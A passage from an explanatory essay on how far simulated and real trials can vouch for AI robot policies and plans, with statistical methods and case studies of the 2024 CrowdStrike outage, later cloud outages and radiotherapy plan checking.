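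The simulator also exposed dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand next to the block with its gripper. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop that still had scissors on it. The team reproduced both failures with real props. These tests did not estimate how often such failures happen, since the team had searched for scenes likely to provoke them.

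### Why rankings are easier than failure rates

Several studies from 2026 found even closer agreement between simulated and real scores. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in a learned simulator and compared the results with the leaderboard of *RoboArena* (2025), where evaluators compare pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which policy is which. The correlation was 0.989, and the simulations took 100 hours of GPU time in total. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 real sessions each and obtained a correlation of 0.983. This test was easier because the simulator was given the movements the policy had already made in the real session, so the policy never had to react to a generated image.

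Simulated and real success rates can correlate strongly across policies even when the simulated rate for each policy is far off. The robots in *SO-101 Bench* (2026) succeeded more often in simulation than in reality under every policy, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The main reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily. Running more simulations with the same heavy bin would not have revealed this difference.

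The researchers advise treating the simulated success rate as an upper limit on the real one. That advice suits their simulator but would have been wrong for the Veo simulator, which underestimated success rates. The error can also depend on the policy. *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a conventional simulator as the reference, found that existing learned simulators tended to turn failed grasps into successes, especially for policies that often failed. Developers therefore cannot measure a simulator's error on one policy and use it to correct the scores of others.

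Automatic scoring adds another error, which helps to explain why rankings are more reliable than estimated failure rates. Researchers can use an AI model to judge thousands of videos instead of watching them. The best judge tested in *FailBench* (2026) was right about 77% of the time. If it makes mistakes equally often on successes and failures, and the policy's true failure rate is p, the measured failure rate is 0.77p + 0.23(1 − p), or 0.23 + 0.54p. A policy that fails 5% of the time appears to fail about 26% of the time, and one that fails 10% of the time about 28%. The order is correct, but both rates are far too high. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using two AI judges and having a person decide the roughly 10% of cases in which they disagreed.

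Zhang's group also found much weaker agreement than the studies above. They tested seven learned simulators against a conventional one, and the best had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference success rates. Repeating the reference tests gave a correlation of 0.942, so random variation does not explain the low figure. One likely explanation is that the group calculated the correlation for each task and then averaged the results, whereas scores that combine many tasks let errors on individual tasks cancel out. Combined scores are acceptable for choosing the best policy overall, but someone with a one-off plan needs an accurate estimate for a single task.

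### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a robot attempts 100 randomly chosen tasks and succeeds in 80, while the simulator predicts 70 successes for the same tasks. The simulator's predicted success rate is 10 percentage points too low. If it then predicts a success rate of 72% on 10,000 more tasks from the same source, the corrected estimate is 82%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that such an estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is. But a poor simulator makes the correction noisier, so the simulated trials add little or no precision.

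Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out how much precision the simulator can add. Let F be the real outcome of a trial, G its simulated outcome and β a weight that determines how much the estimate relies on the simulator. If simulation is so plentiful that its own sampling error is negligible, the remaining uncertainty comes from the n paired trials:

Var(F − βG)/n = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)]/n

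The variance is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G). That choice makes it (1 − ρ²) Var(F)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real outcomes of individual trials. Real trials alone would give Var(F)/n, so using the simulator multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.8 this factor is 0.36, and 100 real trials combined with the simulator give the same precision as about 278 (100/0.36) real trials alone. The margin of error shrinks by 40%, since it is proportional to the square root of the variance.

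With k additional simulated trials instead of an unlimited number, the factor becomes 1 − ρ²k/(k + n). A thousand additional simulated trials would make the estimate from the same 100 real trials about as precise as one from 239 real trials alone.

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes on the same task, whereas the correlations of 0.98 and above that researchers report compare average success rates across policies. If a policy succeeds in 80% of tasks both in simulation and in reality, but its successes in one are independent of its successes in the other, the averages match perfectly but ρ is zero. The outcomes would still agree on 68% of tasks by chance. In *SO-101 Bench*, simulated and real attempts at the same task agreed between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy.

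Measured values of ρ vary widely. The last column of this table gives the formula's result for the correlations that Badithela's and Luo's groups found, assuming unlimited simulation.

| Test | ρ between paired trials | What 100 real trials would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, general policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | 100 |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | 0.07 | 100 |
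| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 153 |
| Robot arm, policy trained on one task | 0.72 | 208 |
| Automated car, distance to nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | About 10,000 |

The practical gains were smaller. With 781 additional simulations, Luo and colleagues' 138 paired trials on intersections were as informative as 807 real ones. This was a favourable case, because the simulator reconstructed the same recorded scenes in which the car had driven. They also measured a distance, which varies continuously, whereas someone estimating a failure rate may see only a few failures.

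On the robot arm, Badithela and colleagues saved a little over 25% of real trials at ρ = 0.72 and over 20% at ρ = 0.59. The formula would give savings of about 52% and 35%. Their method is more conservative because it guarantees valid confidence intervals even for small samples, and it gives the simulated results full weight instead of choosing the best β. Simulation saved no real trials where ρ was −0.05.

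Some of the correlation in the robot-arm tests came from the fourth starting position, which was hard in both simulation and reality. When the researchers left it out, the simulator could not predict which of the remaining attempts would fail. A simulator can therefore have a respectable ρ because it reproduces the difficulty of an obviously hard situation, even if it is little help in distinguishing between ordinary ones.

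The correction also assumes that the additional simulated tasks come from the same source as the real ones. Badithela's group had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took more than 2,000 others from a library of digital models. They removed models with no real counterpart, such as plates. If the remaining library objects were still easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimated success rate would be too high. Running more paired trials with the toy kitchen items would not reveal the error.

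### Whether the next task is like the test tasks

A failure rate measured on test tasks applies to a new task only if the new task could just as easily have been any one of them. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the tasks, including the new one, would not change the probability of any pattern of results. Tasks drawn independently at random from one source satisfy it.

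Suppose developers plan to run 300 tests and then one real task, and the 301 attempts are exchangeable. Before they start, the chance that all 300 tests will succeed and the real task will then fail is at most 1/301, or about 0.33%, because if exactly one attempt fails, that failure is equally likely to fall in any position. Developers don't need a model of how the policy works to use this bound.

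Novel tasks do not meet this condition. When Choromanski and colleagues introduced unfamiliar objects, all the policies had low success rates. The strongest policy often reached for a familiar object, such as a banana when told to pick up a pink brush. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page reports progress scores for a newer policy of 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 on tasks that require new movements. As these scores show, developers can test separately for the kinds of novelty they anticipate, but the rate for familiar tasks does not apply to new ones.

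A failure rate estimated from tests can also be wrong for users who bring no new kinds of task, because they may bring a different mix of easy and hard ones. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control simulated and real robots. The model's success rate fell with each level of difficulty, and it completed none of the hardest tasks in either setting. If a policy fails at 5% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, its average failure rate is 9.5% when 10% of the test tasks are hard. If users do most of the easy jobs themselves, so that half of the tasks they bring are hard, the same policy fails 27.5% of the time.

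Developers can correct for such a shift if they know the failure rate at each level of difficulty and the new mix of difficulties. They can also let evaluators choose the tasks, as *RoboArena* does. Its evaluators made more than 600 comparisons, which ranked policies more accurately than fixed tests at a single site. But they used only one type of robot, as *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out, and evaluators at research institutions may choose different tasks than paying customers would.

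### Updating the planner

Changing the policy breaks exchangeability even if the tasks stay the same, so the old trials do not count as trials of the new version, just as with a retuned controller. An update that improves average performance can still introduce a failure that the old version never had.

It can also make the simulator less accurate. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches situations the others did not, or that exploits a flaw in the simulation. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared learned simulators with a conventional one. The three best policies had reference success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%. An existing learned simulator underestimated these by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, giving scores of about 67%, 69% and 67%. A developer who had improved a policy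 from 82% to 85% would therefore have seen its score fall. The paper's own simulator ranked all eight policies correctly and was never more than 7 points off.

Results from an old version of a policy can help evaluate a new one, as long as nobody treats them as the new version's own results. Luo and colleagues suggest using records of an earlier policy in place of simulator results, although their own experiments all used simulators. Suppose the old version has attempted 10,000 tasks. Developers run the new version on a random 100 of them and compare the paired outcomes. The old record adds a lot of precision if the two versions succeed and fail on nearly the same tasks (high ρ), but almost none if the update has changed the policy's behaviour substantially (low ρ). The paired trials therefore measure how useful the old record still is after an update. The method can easily miss a new failure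 that affects only one task in a thousand, since 100 paired trials will probably not include it.

### An average that hides a certain failure

Even when the tasks are exchangeable and the policy has not changed, an average failure rate may poorly predict whether a particular plan will fail. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a policy had to adjust a bottle lying at different angles. It succeeded every time with the bottle at −60 degrees and failed every time at −80 degrees.

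Two policies can each fail at 2% of tasks in different ways. One fails at random, so trying again usually works, and the chance of two failures in a row is only 0.04%. The other always fails at one class of tasks that makes up 2% of the total, such as those involving bottles at a certain angle, and succeeds at everything else, so trying again never helps. The policies have the same average failure rate, so testers who attempt each task once can't tell them apart unless they examine what the failed tasks have in common.

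Smaller classes may not appear in the tests. If the angle that causes failure occurs in one task in 1,000, the chance that 300 random tests will miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Those 300 runs without a failure would correctly show that the average failure rate is below about 1%, but the person with the bottle would have no warning that the plan will fail.

Pooling results across tasks makes such classes harder to see. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which gives every task the same number of trials, points out that pooling treats the tasks' outcomes as exchangeable. That is reasonable for predicting how the policy will do on a task picked at random from the set, but less so once the user knows which task it is, because the results for that task alone are then more relevant, even if there are far fewer of them.

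Learned simulators are particularly weak at finding the conditions under which a policy starts to fail. Zhang's group selected 60 pairs of similar scenes with sharply different success rates and tested all seven simulators on them. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the simulator understated the difference. For the bottle, four simulators predicted that the policy would do better at the angle where it always failed, and one predicted no difference. The other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, when the actual drop was 100.

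Learned simulators may predict success too often partly because their training data lacks failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested learned simulators on 484 sequences of movements known to fail. After standard training, the simulator predicted something resembling success for 80% of them. Including failed attempts in the training reduced this to 38% on average, which is still too high for a test meant to reveal failures.

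Remote Agent's engineers had faced a similar problem with a plan's possible start times, and found the critical boundaries by studying the planner's model. A neural network has no such readable model. Zhang's group instead changed one feature of a scene, such as an object's position, angle or size, in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. This works for features that someone thinks to vary, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more features are varied.

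### Evidence that builds up across plans

Despite these limits, testing the planner has an advantage over checking plans one at a time, because developers learn more about its future plans from every trial, as long as the planner doesn't change.

Ordinary use can supply some of the best trials if operators record whether each task succeeded. The tasks come directly from the people the policy serves, so they are largely representative as long as demand stays stable. Developers can then simulate the same scenes from their starting images and use the pairs of real and simulated outcomes to correct the simulator. Because they learn about failures only after these happen, this approach is suitable for minor failures, such as dropping a banana, but not for failures that could injure someone's hand.

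As the record grows, developers can also replace the overall average with failure rates for narrower classes of tasks. To show that the rate is below about 1% in each of 20 classes, they would need 300 trials without a failure per class, or 6,000 in total. If each real trial took two minutes, including putting the objects back, one robot would need 200 hours. Paired simulation would reduce the number of real trials needed in classes where ρ is high, and developers could use the resulting rates for every later task until the next update.

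Failure rates for each class of task can help an operator decide how to handle a new task. The robot might work alone on the kinds of task it rarely fails at, and a person might supervise the others. For the policy with the bottle, this would require dividing the tasks by the bottle's angle and measuring that angle before the robot starts.

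## CrowdStrike, 2024: a tested program given an untested input

A program can pass all its tests and still fail every time on one class of inputs, as the robot policy did with the bottle at −80 degrees. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent such an input, a small data file, to the extensively tested software on its customers' computers. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

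### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the sensor, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. One is to release a new version of the sensor, which contains program code. CrowdStrike tests the code in parts and as a whole, stress-tests it, and then releases it in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

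The second kind of update is a file of rules, not code, that describe suspicious behaviour. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads them. These content files let CrowdStrike respond to new methods of attack without changing the program. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports that before the outage CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates a day, each to all customers at once. Before release, a checker called the Content Validator examined the rules, but CrowdStrike did not routinely load each new rule into a working sensor. Cautious customers who stayed a version behind on the program still received new content files when everyone else did.

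A content file determines which parts of the sensor's code run, and some of those parts may never have run before. CrowdStrike stresses that the file is configuration data and not code, but that describes only its format.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

In February 2024 a new version of the sensor introduced a template for rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers sometimes abuse. Engineers write a rule by filling in the template's fields. Each field holds either a pattern, which the sensor compares with one value describing what it has observed, or a wildcard, which matches anything.

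According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Until July, every test and every live rule had a wildcard in the last field, which hid the mismatch because the sensor did not check a field that accepted any value.

| Date in 2024 | What the sensor received | Last field |
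|---|---|---|
| Up to the release on 28 February | 12 automated test cases | Wildcard |
| 5 March | A stress test on various operating systems and workloads | Matched any value |
| 5 March to 24 April | Four rules in live use | Wildcard |
| 19 July | Two more rules in live use | A specific pattern in one of them |

The Content Validator accepted the July rule because it also expected 21 values. It checked rules against the same definitions file that supplied the fields in the engineers' editing tool, so the validator and the editing tool had the same error.

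When Windows next reported activity on a named pipe, the interpreter tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list and treated the contents as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid. Such an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows itself crashed. The faulty file was already on the disk, and the sensor loads early when a computer starts so that it can catch malware that does the same, so restarting a machine could bring the crash back.

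CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected machines that connected afterwards but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. By 29 July the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its level in the week before the update.

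### What the earlier successes were worth

CrowdStrike said it released the July rules because of the tests in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of earlier rules from the same template. None of the three could have revealed the fault, because the tests and the earlier rules all had a wildcard in the last field, and the Content Validator worked from the wrong number of values.

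The four earlier rules had worked in live use for about three to four and a half months. That is excellent evidence about those rules, but they count as only four trials for judging a new rule, however many machines each one ran on. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, on the share of new rules that fail. Even this bound did not apply to the July rule, because it was the first to use the last field.

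A longer record of clean content files would have given only limited assurance. At 11 files a day, a company releases about 4,000 a year. After a year without a bad file, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 4,000 on the failure rate, which still allows for three bad files the next year. Releasing files faster wouldn't lower that yearly number, because the bound per file falls only in proportion to the number of files released. To limit the expected number of bad files to one per decade, the company would need 30 clean years at the same pace, with no change in the kind of files it released.

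A few well-chosen tests would have helped more. An all-values suite like Remote Agent's would start with a rule containing 21 wildcards, then replace each in turn with a specific pattern. That takes 22 cases, one of which would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike has since added tests with a specific pattern in each field of every template. Loading the July file into a single test machine would almost certainly have exposed the fault too, because the crash did not depend on anything unusual about the machine. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release, even when its template has already passed.

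### A content file compared with a plan

The sensor resembles the executor in an AI planning system, since both are tested programs that act on new instructions from elsewhere. The CrowdStrike case is a reason to check more than the format of a language model's plan, even though the plan, like the July rule, is only data. The rule was correct according to the template's definition, but it triggered a fault that had been in the tested sensor for almost five months. A plan with no mistake in it can likewise fail because it is the first to use a faulty part of the executor.

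Suppose the battery system's executor has opened and closed valves in hundreds of plans but has never set one to 40%. A plan that includes this step relies on untested code, even if the step makes good engineering sense. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording the commands and ranges of values the executor has already used on real equipment. Software can then flag any plan that goes outside this record, and someone can test the new command separately before the plan begins. This would not catch a dangerous combination of familiar commands.

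People wrote CrowdStrike's rules in a form with a fixed number of fields. A forty-step plan can vary in many more ways, so a suite of 22 tests would cover much less of what it might do. A content file also runs repeatedly on millions of machines, whereas a plan for one plant is one-off. Ten hours of extra testing would have amounted to about four thousandths of a second for each of the 8.5 million machines. The number of machines made the failure far more damaging than a bad plan for one computer would have been, but it also made CrowdStrike's main remedy possible.

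### Trying a file on 1% of machines

Several of CrowdStrike's remedies protect directly against this fault and others like it. The company corrected the number of values and made its build tools compare that number with the template's definition. It also added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list.

Staged release covers a much wider range of faults, including ones nobody has thought of. CrowdStrike now releases every new rule first to a small group of machines (a canary), then to successively larger groups. After each step it waits, collects data, and reverses the release if something goes wrong. Customers can choose whether to receive content files among the first or later, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). In case a release still goes wrong, CrowdStrike has added a recovery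 feature to the sensor that puts a machine into safe mode when it keeps crashing, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

If the 8.5 million machines had been the whole fleet and CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to a random 1% of them, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 8.4 million would have been spared, provided that the company stopped the release before the next stage. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file in July, so a half-hour first stage would have been too short unless software had halted the release automatically.

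If none of the 85,000 machines had crashed, the rule of three would have put the file's crash rate below 3 in 85,000, or at most about 300 crashes among the remaining machines. This is much better evidence than a record of earlier files, because it comes from the file itself. But it depends on the first group being a random sample. If the group consists of volunteers and the file crashes only a type of old computer that hospitals use, the first stage may miss the problem.

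Crashing 85,000 computers would still be a serious incident, so it makes sense to test on far fewer first. If a file crashes one machine in a hundred, testing it on 300 machines has a 95% chance of causing at least one crash. A company can run that many test machines itself, then use the 1% stage to look for rarer faults.

Staged release needs many similar copies of a system, so that the first group shows how the rest are likely to behave. Problems must also appear before the next stage begins, and the change must be reversible. CrowdStrike's file easily met the first two conditions. Reversing the change was harder because many machines needed manual repair, but a small first stage would have limited how many did.

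The second condition failed at Microsoft in October 2025. Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications, already released customers' configuration changes in stages and checked the health of its servers at each one, but the whole process took only 5 to 10 minutes. On 29 October a bad configuration passed every check because the crash came from a cleanup task that ran later (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). By then the system had saved the bad configuration as its "last known good" version, the one it would use to reverse a failed release.

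Microsoft changed the processing so that such faults show up within ten seconds at each stage, and lengthened the release to about 45 minutes. It also designed a separate process for every server that loads each new configuration first and handles no customer traffic, so a crash there doesn't affect customers. Microsoft has since reported that these safeguards are fully deployed. A software company can run such a trial on every server because an extra copy of a program takes few resources.

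An attack may spread while a security update waits between stages. But Tiwari and colleagues report that Azure Front Door sends its attack-signature data through several stages, with more than 12 hours of waiting. CrowdStrike's July update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm. An attack already under way might justify releasing rules against it faster, but there would usually still be time to load the file on a few test machines first.

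### The same gap at Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Two large outages in 2025 followed a similar course. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on one of them. On 29 May Google added code to the system that checks whether customers' requests comply with their usage limits. It released the code region by region, but the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy data was present, and no such data arrived during the release. On 12 June a policy with blank fields was inserted, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks and crashed in every region. Google (2025) said that an automated update had inserted the policy and that the outage lasted three hours.

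Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. They could act so quickly because the developers had included an off switch. But switching off the code did not restore service everywhere immediately. In the largest regions, all the restarting programs overloaded a shared database, and full recovery in one of those regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

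Google argues in its report that a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. The flag would have done so only if a policy with blank fields had arrived while the code was still partly switched off. Google's other main remedy, spreading the data itself gradually, does not depend on that timing.

Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, had its outage on 18 November. Its software recognises automated visitors with a machine learning model, and a file lists the features the model should consider. A program generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. A change to database permissions produced duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally used about 60 features and had reserved memory for 200, and it failed when a file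 listed more than that. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but this did not protect its customers. Queries to updated parts of the database produced a bad file, while other queries still produced a good one. Each new file, good or bad, went to every machine, so the network kept failing and recovering, which led engineers to suspect an attack. The same could happen if a company updated an AI planner on a few servers at a time but let each plan from those servers take full effect at once.

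Less than three weeks later, another near-instant configuration change at Cloudflare disrupted about 28% of the applications behind its network for roughly 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). In May 2026 Cloudflare finished extending staged release, with automatic reversal, to configuration for the products that handle customer traffic. Teams could have done this earlier, but it took each of them a lot of work, so the practice was inconsistent. A shared tool now does most of that work. A system that cannot read a new file also keeps using the previous one, and this fallback works even when a bad file reaches every machine.

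All three companies had released code in stages but sent the data it depended on everywhere at once. A simple rule could have caught Google's blank fields or Cloudflare's oversized file, but CrowdStrike's file passed a checker that used the template's definition. These cases come from a search for failures, so they cannot show how often instant releases go wrong. Most of CrowdStrike's daily updates evidently did not crash its customers' computers.

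### When there is only one plant

Engineers cannot try a plan for a single power plant or spacecraft on 1% of the machines first, because there is only one. If the battery system needs a new pump, they do not have 85,000 other batteries in the same condition to test the plan on. They can test it first on a simulator or a test rig, but a rig only approximates the plant, whereas Microsoft's spare process runs the same software as the server it protects.

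The operators can instead divide the plan by steps. They carry out the first few reversible steps, compare measurements with the plan's predictions, and continue only if the two match. For the battery, they might reduce the load, start the spare pump and watch the temperature for ten minutes before closing any valves. If the pack warms faster than predicted, they can reduce the load further or disconnect it.

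This kind of trial can supply the outside evidence that repeated simulation could not. Suppose the ten-minute trial would reveal nine out of ten errors in the model of the spare pump that would ruin the plan, and would never raise a false alarm. If the pump then behaves as predicted, the chance that the model contains such an error falls from the earlier 5% to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.95), or about 0.5%. The upper limit on the plan's chance of failure falls from about 5.1% to 0.6%.

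A plan's first steps are weaker evidence about its later ones than a first group of machines is about the rest of a fleet, because each machine in that group runs the complete file. Operators who reduce the load successfully learn almost nothing about whether a valve will stick at step 30. Trying the early steps first is useful mainly when they depend on the same equipment and assumptions as the later, more dangerous ones, so the order of the steps matters.

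Another Cloudflare outage, on 20 February 2026, shows the value of both gradual execution and the order of steps. An automated task was supposed to remove certain customers' internet addresses from the network. Because of a bug in a database request, it received a list of all 4,306 blocks of addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare and began removing them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that an engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had removed about 1,100 blocks, or 25%. At that pace, the rest would have taken about two and a half more hours.

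Many customers could restore their connections by announcing their addresses again from Cloudflare's control panel. But for about 300 blocks of addresses, the servers had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and recovery took until 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the task stopped. If the task had withdrawn addresses first and waited before deleting any settings, customers might have recovered much faster. The task resembled a staged release more than a plan for one plant would, because it repeated similar operations on many customers' addresses. Still, plant operators can use the same ordering by scheduling a pause before the steps that are hard to undo.

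Cloudflare had not planned a pause, and its engineers learned of the problem from failures on one of its own websites. Tuber and Trumic propose an automatic limit that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much of the network. For a one-off plan, engineers would have to set such limits before the plan starts, for example a maximum temperature at each pause, and make sure it is safe to stop there. Stopping partway can be worse than not starting or finishing, for example when the valves to the failed pump are closed but the spare is not yet running.

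Some plans cannot begin with a useful step that can be undone. A spacecraft that fires its engine to enter orbit around a planet may have only one opportunity, and stopping halfway can lose the mission. Its operators can still test the sensors, point the spacecraft and warm up the engine beforehand. The 12-hour scenario that Deep Space 1's managers dropped, which did not use the engine, would have offered a similar trial.

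## Radiotherapy: checking a new treatment plan for every patient

A radiotherapy plan fits only one patient's body, so a hospital cannot release it in stages the way CrowdStrike now releases its files. Since complex treatments arrived in the 1990s, hospitals have commonly tested each new plan before treating the patient by delivering it to a phantom, a plastic or water-filled stand-in with radiation detectors. Many hospitals now run fewer of these hardware tests. Studies suggest that the tests miss most bad plans, and the newest treatments leave no time for them.

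### A hardware test for each plan

The usual treatment machine, a linear accelerator, sends X-rays into the patient from many directions while motor-driven metal leaves shape the beam. Before treatment, staff scan the patient and outline the tumour and nearby organs on the images (contouring). Planning software then searches for leaf positions, beam angles and amounts of radiation that give the tumour its prescribed dose and limit the dose to the organs. Because anatomy differs, each patient gets a new plan.

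The software is the planner and the accelerator is the executor. The planner's world model consists of the scan, which shows the tissue density at each point, and a beam model, which the hospital usually bases on measurements of its own machine.

*A pathway away from measurement-based patient-specific QA* (Barnes, 2025) describes how hospitals used to rely on regular machine tests and a separate calculation of each plan's radiation dose. When machines began moving the leaves during treatment, hospitals found it harder to be sure that the calculated dose would be delivered. They added the phantom test, which checks the calculation, the transfer of data to the machine and the delivery together.

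Physicists usually compare the measured and calculated doses by computing a gamma value for each measured point. With tolerances of 3% in dose and 3 mm in distance, gamma is the smallest value of √((distance/3 mm)² + (dose difference/3%)²) over all points of the calculated dose. A point passes if its gamma is 1 or less. For example, if the best match is 1 mm away and differs by 2%, gamma is about 0.75. A plan typically passes if at least 95% of its points do. This pass rate gives every point the same weight, so physicists can't tell from it whether the failing points would lie in muscle or in the spinal cord.

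*Error detection sensitivity and operational efficiency* (Wolter, Ghannam and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at a proton therapy centre in Dresden spend 150 to 180 minutes preparing and checking one plan. Setting up, irradiating and removing a phantom takes another 45 to 60 minutes. But patients usually receive the same plan many times. Over the 33 sessions of the plan in the Dresden study, three hours of testing comes to about five and a half minutes per session.

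### One bad plan in 18

The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core, a US audit organisation, provides phantoms to hospitals that want to take part in clinical trials. Staff scan the phantom, plan its treatment and irradiate it as they would a patient, and the auditors then examine the dose it received. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, 2019) covered 337 irradiations of head-and-neck phantoms. Eighteen failed the audit, despite generous tolerances of 7% in dose and 4 mm in distance. The hospitals' own measurements had flagged only one of the 18. The auditors flagged 13 of them when they recalculated the doses with separate software.

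The false acceptance rate was therefore 94% for measurement and 28% for recalculation. Both rates are rough because there were few bad plans, but their 95% confidence intervals (about 73% to 100% and 10% to 53%) do not overlap.

Recalculation also raised more false alarms, as a stricter threshold would, but a stricter threshold does not explain the whole difference between the two methods. The area under the curve, which measures how well a test separates good cases from bad across all possible thresholds, was 0.79 for recalculation and 0.60 for measurement. A randomly chosen bad plan therefore looked worse than a randomly chosen good one about 79% of the time under recalculation and 60% under measurement, compared with 50% for guessing.

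A calculation reveals more than a test on the real machine partly because many of the faults are calculation errors, which recalculation is designed to find. Calculation errors affected 68% of the phantoms that failed such audits and 17% of those that passed, according to figures cited in *Survey results of 3D-CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* (Mehrens, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), and poor beam models were a widespread cause. The auditors also used standard beam models for each class of machine, so a hospital's faulty beam data could not distort the check. A hospital that recalculates with its own data may not detect as many faults.

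A phantom measurement may miss a bad beam model, even though it should reveal one too because the detectors record a real dose. Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck*. They took 30 good plans, created 30 versions with deliberate errors, and checked all 60 in several ways.

| Check | Bad plans missed, of 30 | Good plans flagged, of 30 |
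|---|---|---|
| Phantom measurement, judged by gamma | 7 | 9 |
| Recalculation, judged by gamma | 16 | 1 |
| Recalculation, judged by dose to the tumour region | 4 | 9 |

Measurement did not reliably detect errors in tissue density, because physicists have to recalculate the plan for a uniform phantom before comparing doses, and that step removes the patient's densities. Measurement also missed some beam-model errors, which can be too small for the detector to resolve or fall within the allowance for positioning the phantom. Recalculation missed far fewer bad plans when the team directly compared doses in the tumour region instead of using gamma, so the choice of pass rule mattered at least as much as the choice between measuring and calculating. The team set the thresholds on the same 60 plans, which makes all three results look somewhat better than they would on new plans. They also left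 out machine faults, because recalculation cannot detect them.

How staff respond to a failed measurement can weaken the test further. Tran, Larouche and colleagues (2026), in *COMP Report*, surveyed 45 Canadian centres and found that the most common response was to measure again and the least common was to make a new plan. Measuring again is reasonable, since a badly placed phantom can cause a failure. But Barnes cites a recent British survey in which 23% of respondents had never changed a plan because of these tests. Either those respondents' plans were all good, or the tests had little influence on what their patients received.

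### Rewriting the plan on the treatment table

Over weeks of treatment, a patient's tumour may shrink, and the bladder is fuller on some days than on others. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient on the treatment table and can rewrite the plan to fit that day's anatomy. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. While the patient stays in position, software proposes new contours, staff correct them, the planner computes a new plan, and someone approves it before the machine delivers it.

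The new plan is normally used for a single session, unlike a conventional plan. A phantom test is impossible because the patient is already on the table, and a long delay would make the plan out of date. Hospitals rely on several other checks, most of which they also use for conventional plans.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent recalculation of the dose | Errors in the planner's dose calculation | Machine faults, wrong contours, errors in data shared with the planner |
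| Log files, the machine's own record of a delivery | Wrong or corrupted plan data, recorded leaf positions that differ from the plan | Faults in the sensors that supply the log, changes in the patient |
| Scans and detectors used during treatment | A misplaced patient, changed anatomy, incomplete delivery | Some calibration errors |
| Routine machine tests | Drift in the machine's output, misaligned parts | Errors in a particular plan |
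| Periodic end-to-end phantom tests | Faults anywhere between the scan and the delivered dose | One-time mistakes by staff, faults that arise after the test |

In adaptive treatment, only recalculation and other software checks can stop a bad plan before the patient receives it. The log exists only after the machine has delivered the plan. If a course has many sessions, staff may be able to compensate later for an error in one, but this is much harder when the whole dose comes in a few large sessions.

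### Correct calculations from wrong inputs

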